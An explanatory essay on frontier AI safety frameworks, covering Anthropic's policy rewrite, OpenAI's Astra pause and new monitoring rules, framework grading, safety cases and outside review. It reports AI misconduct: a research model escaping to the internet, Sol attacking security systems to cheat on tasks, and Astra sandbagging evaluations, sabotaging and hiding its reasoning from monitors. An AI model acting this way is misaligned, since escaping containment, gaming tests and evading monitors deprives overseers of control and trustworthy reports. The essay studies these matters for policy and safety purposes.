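Security matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without these filters. Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve access to the weights, make permissions expire, ban unapproved software, and plant fake weights that raise an alarm if anyone accesses them. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits a second, long enough to give the security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

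These controls are mainly meant to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause this. This is a fair argument about likelihood, but a single employee who leaked the weights online could also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The change also came just before the company had to meet the standard.

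The design is weakest at the next level up. Anthropic's second threshold covers models that could replace the few hundred world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind users such as teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that would defeat such a team, probably including security at about SL4. But its own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of request, and advice to policymakers on detecting an attack. A much more capable attacker could therefore face safeguards no stronger than those for the first threshold.

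### From escalating levels to recommendations

Anthropic did not always separate what it would do from what it thought the industry should do. It described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean the company would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model.

Anthropic loosened the commitment in stages. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some specific controls with required results and stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. It explained, correctly, that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, but the change also meant that outsiders could not see the tests for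 the next level before the company reached it.

Anthropic's policy had also included an exception based on competitors' actions from the beginning. Williams and Freund trace it to a footnote in the 2023 version, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version's exception was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

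Until version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic's policy began with strong future safeguards, which the company could weaken if others did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. SL4 security became a recommendation for the industry. The policy no longer sets out levels beyond the next one, though Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had.

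The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to crossing. The old policy set this threshold at models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, two weeks before the threshold was removed, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, and its new Risk Reports cover similar ground. The public has therefore probably not lost much information, but Anthropic no longer has to make a case that the risk is acceptable.

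The remaining pause commitments are in an appendix, where Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are as good. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not to delay.

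Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries people most. "Highly capable" also refers only to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could help design a new pandemic would not trigger a delay unless it met that threshold too. Anthropic's November declaration that it had met the threshold was not based on any current model, so it did not clearly bring either promise into force. Anthropic has always been free to pause whenever it likes, as it clarified in version 3.1.

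### The argument over the change

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective-action problem. The public's risk depends on all developers, so if careful developers stop, they leave careless ones to set the pace of development. Suppose three companies each face 100 attempts at misuse a year. The careful company blocks 90 of them and its two rivals block 50 each, so 110 attempts succeed. If the careful company pauses, falls behind and loses its users, all 300 attempts go to the rivals and 150 succeed, 40 more than if it had continued.

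The result depends on the rivals having equally capable models. If the careful company is well ahead, a pause keeps a dangerous ability off the market, which is presumably why Anthropic retained its promise to delay in that case. The calculation also omits any effect on other people's behaviour. For example, a leading company that paused and explained why might persuade a government to restrain the others. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while rivals with weak safeguards move ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before finding out what a pause would do.

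Anthropic also argues that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean very expensive safeguards or a halt. This is a defect of strict tiers, since a developer that grades its own models will be tempted to grade them leniently, and the temptation grows with the burden an honest grade would bring. Outside testing would address the problem while keeping the requirement for safeguards or a halt, but Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations yet exist to do comprehensive reviews.

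Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise that had won it the trust of employees, customers and policymakers. The footnotes are a partial defence, since they show that the commitment was never unconditional. But Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave people the impression that it was binding and didn't correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls the old commitments "implied", while others think they were firmer.

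Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI in a personal capacity, began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options for the company. It could have kept the pledge, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk when they added a lot. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the pledge, explain why, and offer something else. They value the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment and other safeguards, because other companies publish nothing as systematic about models used only by their own staff.

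Williams and Freund still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A Risk Report disclosing high risk will not cause as much alarm as a pause would have. Other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may copy the weaker pledge without the added transparency. They also argue that a company which thinks only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying very capable models.

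Their preference for honesty is partly persuasive. A pledge that a company will not keep is worse than none, because other people rely on it. But an honest statement of intentions cannot replace a tier, because it imposes no consequence when the safeguards are missing. Six months later, OpenAI had to decide what to do at a tier that still imposed a consequence.

### Astra reaches the Critical tier

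On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to halt further development at Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet comply with new security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. A White House official told reporters that the company had volunteered its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

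This was one of several pauses that year, and they had different causes:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 20 July | Paused staff access to a model built for long tasks, then restored limited access | The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed |
| After the July breach | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra |
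| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Possible Critical cyber capability |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | New security requirements were in place |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

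Only the August decision on Astra followed directly from a tier. In the July case, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), and again in September, the company stopped because something had already gone wrong. The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in the tiers. The framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and Astra was the first model OpenAI gave that rating, so the requirement did not cover the model behind the breach.

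By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm Astra's rating. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On that test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

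OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards could stop both criminals and the model itself. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the calculation leaves out OpenAI's classifiers and account checks, but it shows why OpenAI needs those safeguards in addition to refusals.

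To assess the danger from the model itself, OpenAI designed a test based on the July breach. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and deliberately left a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but Astra was trained after the well-known breach, so it should be expected to do well on a test based on it.

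The evidence about monitoring was less reassuring. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before acting. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls that text better than Sol does and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly when it told the model to try. Even so, Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and its tier makes monitoring more important.

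OpenAI released Astra four weeks after concluding that it might be Critical, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Four weeks is a short time to strengthen the defences around such a model, and OpenAI alone decided that they were good enough. But the possible Critical rating did lead the company to delay a valuable product, restrict some of its own research and tell the public why, despite competition. This weakens the claim that no company can pause on its own in a competitive market, at least for a few weeks. Whether a company would accept a delay of a year is still unknown.

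### OpenAI rewrites its rules

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework on 18 August. It admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which a model used tools. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the most serious alerts are false alarms, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

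According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Pachocki told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency", and OpenAI presented the changes as part of a broader tightening rather than simply a reaction to the breach. There was some doubt about who would carry them out. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

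The September pause showed that the August measures were not enough. A research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, though this time monitors caught it. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The requirements OpenAI published on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* go further. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. During research, the model trains without live internet access while teams of other models try to break out of the same kind of closed environment. Before employees can use the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended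 and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Outside parties also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

If a research model reaches the internet, the system now pauses the work automatically, without waiting for staff to rule out a false alarm. A central Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output also stops if the Control Room fails. The 35 seconds start with the order, so the speed of detection still matters more than the speed of the shutdown.

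These reviews apply at fixed points in a model's life, whatever its rating. That fixes much of the weakness that led to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's duty to contain a model no longer depends on a Critical rating. OpenAI still uses the older levels alongside the reviews. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the November model was rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks and for self-improvement. Using both is better than using either alone, because a review at every stage catches models whose abilities the tests have underestimated, while the rating determines how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI said it had already held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

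## Checking that a framework is sound and followed

Judging a safety framework requires checking whether the document describes adequate protection and whether the developer follows it. A developer may do less than its framework promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A developer may also take precautions that it never writes down. Outsiders can check the framework by reading it carefully, because it is public, but the developer largely controls the evidence needed to check its conduct.

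### Grading the documents

In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric for grading safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, but they did not use it to grade any company. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI object that criteria such as "robustness" do not specify which practices would satisfy them. They wrote 65 narrower criteria and applied them to all twelve published frameworks.

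The criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, so a company scores well if its framework resembles risk management in nuclear power or aviation. Each criterion has a checklist. A company gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 25% for partial treatment, 50% if important gaps remain, 75% if the gaps are minor and 100% for an exemplary answer. Scores of 10% and 90% are also possible. A firm commitment ("we will") earns more than a tentative one ("we may consider"). Two researchers assigned the initial scores, two others checked all 780 for consistency, and the team published its reasons for each one.

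One criterion on acceptable risk, for example, is whether a company has described, at least in words, the most harm it will accept in each domain. Meta scored 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI scored 50% because it gave a figure (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but only for misuse. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Another criterion requires a probability as well as a severity, and no company scored above 10% on that.

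The overall score is the average of four components, which count equally:

| Company | Governance | Safeguards | Analysis and evaluation | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
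| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. Scores are this low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately took their standard from industries with decades of practice. Comparing companies with each other is more informative. A company that copied the highest-scoring company's approach to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

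AI companies could improve most by copying each other in governance, where the combined best answers reach 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company without them has chosen not to adopt them. In analysis and evaluation, the combined best answers reach only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods needed there may not exist yet, which fits the trouble developers have had estimating probabilities.

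Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. They are much vaguer about what the decision should depend on. None sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The median score for safeguards against loss of control is 6%, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do. Nine companies score zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three score at most 10%. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a workstream for this, so it is feasible for a developer.

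Oversight is also weak. Seven companies score zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic describes a dedicated risk executive in any detail. All twelve companies score zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The ranking deserves some caution. Campos and Papadatos helped write both the standard and the study, and SaferAI discloses that it contributed to G42's framework, which came third. The order also depends on how the components are weighted. Without the governance component, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic and G42 would fall to fifth. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers companies' wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which included the pause commitment that the company dropped in February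 2026.

The scores also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. A company can earn credit for a capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. For someone drafting a framework, the published comments on individual passages are therefore more useful than the rankings.

Stelling and colleagues also used a check that needs no rubric: they compared two versions of the same company's framework and looked for weaker wording. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling in the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024, but its next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate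 governance function". The companies may have had good reasons for these changes, but neither gave a clear justification.

### Grading what companies do

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. The commitments covered red-teaming, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on major social problems. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of what all sixteen had done by the end of 2024.

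Wang and colleagues split these into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so a company could raise its score by publishing more.

OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four. The other five members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) all scored at least 60% and made up the rest of the top six. The average was 53%. Companies that signed earlier tended to do better, which may partly explain Apple's low score, since it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

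Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven scoring zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together met eight of a possible 15 indicators.

A company that scored zero here may still have kept its promise. Developers have good reason to keep security details secret, and some signatories hardly train models of their own. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so Wang and colleagues could not see what a company did privately or shared only with the government. The documents also don't show whether a company with a high score would have done the same things without the commitments.

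Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty. The White House created no way to monitor them and often worded them too vaguely to show what would count as success. Wang and colleagues recommend specifying the evidence that would satisfy each commitment and suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, both of which would have taken little effort in 2023.

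The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rates companies on both their documents and their conduct. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of the six domains of the July 2026 edition. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) also ranks Anthropic highest, but reports that the industry as a whole is failing to deal with existential threats.

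First place in this index means only that a company did better than the others. Krishan reports that the panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Amodei, the company's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the system. If that is so, the developer cannot check some uses of its own models, and neither can a grader working from the developer's documents.

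### Safety cases

Graders look for commitments across a whole framework, while a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers use for frontier models: the model is unable to cause the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Inability is usually the easiest to test, but developers can no longer argue it once models become capable enough, so they increasingly have to rely on the other two.

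Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of argument in an October 2025 Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models would act on goals of their own. Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR. In its more elaborate August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic sets out eight claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The first is that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities. Later claims include that serious misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice, that safeguards would probably limit the damage, and that the company has thought of enough ways things could go wrong.

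Breaking the argument up like this lets a critic challenge one claim at a time and shows how much the conclusion depends on combining them. Anthropic calls unknown misalignment that is severe and present in all situations "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

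Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such misalignment was one in five before considering the evidence, and that each independent line of evidence cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. Four independent lines would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If all four rested on the same assumption, they would count as only one, and the chance would be about 8%. A shared assumption is a real possibility here, since Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

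A safety case can also become a formality that misses serious hazards. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because of its long service, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. An AI developer faces the same temptation to assume safety when it writes the safety case for a model it already wants to release.

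An audit does not necessarily check the substance of a company's safety work. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised outside compliance reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the right people had received a report without checking whether its conclusions were true.

Procedures can also run smoothly while a safeguard is failing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for telling the public, but the gap was in one of the safeguards it describes in most detail, and it went unnoticed for longer than many models stay in use.

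### What outside reviewers can see

Third-party evaluation can catch what a developer has missed or understated, provided that the reviewer sees enough. METR did three pieces of work on Anthropic in autumn 2026, on quite different terms. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined one part of the August report. In November, METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, along with a review of the August report's coverage of that subject.

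| Work | Evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal version of the Risk Report and nothing else | Could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

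The November work shows that better access can reveal more uncertainty than a public report conveys. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

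METR, which derived its figure of 1.97 from the private version of the report, suggested that Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling the acceleration roughly twofold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling, so readers needed to know whether "less than 2" meant 1.3 or 1.97. The public wording was not false, but only people with the private report could find out which it meant.

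METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. Its verdict on the February report had been similarly split, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives some of the reasons. METR doubted that surveys like Anthropic's give well-calibrated answers, and objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

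Even in November, Anthropic could refuse individual requests for access, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. After the redactions, METR could tell readers which important evidence it had been unable to discuss, but readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". The team said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it, and the judgement was not unanimous. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read her colleagues' report and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

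An evaluator's independence depends partly on its funding. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it model access and free usage, which it also uses for its own research (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The dependence on access seems the more serious problem, because a developer that dislikes a review can refuse the next one. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would remove the company's choice in the matter.

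Other developers have also allowed outside scrutiny, though less of it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it. Comparing four companies in one exercise also makes it harder for any of them to dismiss the questions as unreasonable.

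### How developers have answered

Anthropic replied to METR through Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, citing commercial secrecy and the danger of teaching competitors to speed up their own research.

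The second reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research would increase the risk that METR was measuring. But it does not explain why the public report was more confident than the private one. Anthropic could have published "just below 2, and possibly above it" without helping a competitor. The company has responded to criticism in other ways. METR expected it to amend the February report after the review. After Anthropic made an announcement about independent evaluators, Jurkovic and colleagues expected later reviews to have better terms than theirs.

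Industry has answered the complaint that frameworks leave too much to discretion. The Frontier Model Forum warns that static thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues accept that some flexibility is sensible while the science is uncertain, but note that it leaves outsiders little to verify. A company can reconcile these positions by keeping the freedom to change its framework and publishing what it changed, when, and why, as Anthropic did at length for version 3.0 of its policy.

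### Questions to put to any framework

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| What finding would make the company stop, and who decides? | It "may consider" a pause "as appropriate", and the executives who set the release date decide |
| How much harm will it accept, and at what probability? | Words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no definition |
| How would it notice a danger that is not on its list? | It tests only for the categories it already has |
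| What shows that the safeguards work? | A list of controls, with no test results and no pass mark |
| What has changed since the last version? | "Will" has become "may", and nobody explains why |
| What did outside reviewers see? | Only a report that the company wrote |
| Who controls what the reviewers publish? | The company can veto or edit the text, and readers cannot tell whether it did |
| When did the company last disclose a failure of its own? | Never |

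## How frameworks reach legislators and think tanks

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, so people who want a more lasting commitment usually turn to legislators. Few legislators have staff with the time or training to define a catastrophic risk or design an audit from scratch, so they mostly work from text written by others, such as companies, expert commissions, advocacy groups and think tanks. Washington received a great deal of this text in 2026, but Congress had enacted none of it by early December.

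### Draft laws from companies

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a "transparency framework" as a model for legislation. It would cover only the largest developers, with suggested cut-offs of roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research and capital spending. Each developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of its tests on each new model, and lying about compliance would be illegal. Developers would choose their own safeguards. Anthropic already did most of this, so such a law would have required few changes from it while binding competitors that did less.

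In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had shown to members of Congress. A spokesperson confirmed that the bill contained the proposals in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which the company had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

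Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

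The figures of 50 people and $1 billion match those in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may step in. The draft also requires the risk to be "imminent", whereas SB 53 requires it to be "material". A model that could help a terrorist group at some point in the next two years might well pose a material risk, but a judge could easily decide that the risk was not imminent.

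Anthropic had a recent reason to care about limits on government power. The Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to two of the company's models because of their hacking abilities, as Representative Ted Lieu pointed out in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the draft would stop other federal departments from suspending a model under the new framework, though the government might keep other legal powers. It would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Requiring the government to persuade a judge is a reasonable protection against arbitrary orders, but the threshold is harder to defend because it would apply even when the evidence of a lesser danger was overwhelming.

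Other developers have lobbied for rules. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Such a body would let the industry help administer the rules as well as propose them.

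### The California commission

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill, in September 2024. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, to lead a group of experts advising on how the state should govern frontier models. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited public comment, and finished the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. They took no position on any bill. Their recommendations included more disclosure by developers, outside verification, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

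Advice from a commission like this has an advantage over a company's draft because the official who has to sign the law asked for it. Newsom could accept a new bill much more easily if his own experts had recommended its main ideas. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, drew on the recommendations when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025, and Newsom signed it in September.

Under the approach now called "trust but verify", companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) trace the approach to the California commission. They are well placed to know but not detached, since Cuéllar co-wrote the report and Scott Singer, its lead writer, was also a lead writer for the commission.

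### Advocacy groups and coalition letters

In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill. The sponsor takes an idea to a legislator, helps draft the text, finds witnesses for hearings and organises support. Encode, which began as a youth campaign on AI, sponsored SB 53 with the policy group Secure AI Project and an economic-justice organisation. A small group has far more influence over a bill's wording as a sponsor than it could get by writing an open letter, because it is still involved when a clause has to change at short notice.

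Congress has no equivalent formal role for advocacy groups, so they mostly endorse or criticise what members propose. For example, at least four AI safety groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, backed Rep. Lieu's bill, according to his office.

A coalition letter shows legislators how widely a demand is shared. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models. They also asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included Encode and the Secure AI Project, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which are not AI safety organisations.

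The letter also shows how much some of these groups had changed their position in a year. SB 53 relies on frameworks that the companies write themselves, but two of the bill's sponsors were now asking for "the government, not AI companies" to set the standards. The signatories cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. The letter gave legislators no text to copy, and the signatories did not specify what the standards should contain or how to measure compliance, which are the hardest parts to write.

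### What think tanks contribute

Think tanks often become involved well before there is a bill. Karnofsky's 2024 essay for Carnegie explained if-then commitments to policymakers when only a few companies had adopted them. Carnegie's 2026 report came after a law had passed and addresses questions that a statute leaves open, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Agencies have to answer these questions with or without advice, so a careful report can have considerable influence at this stage with little publicity.

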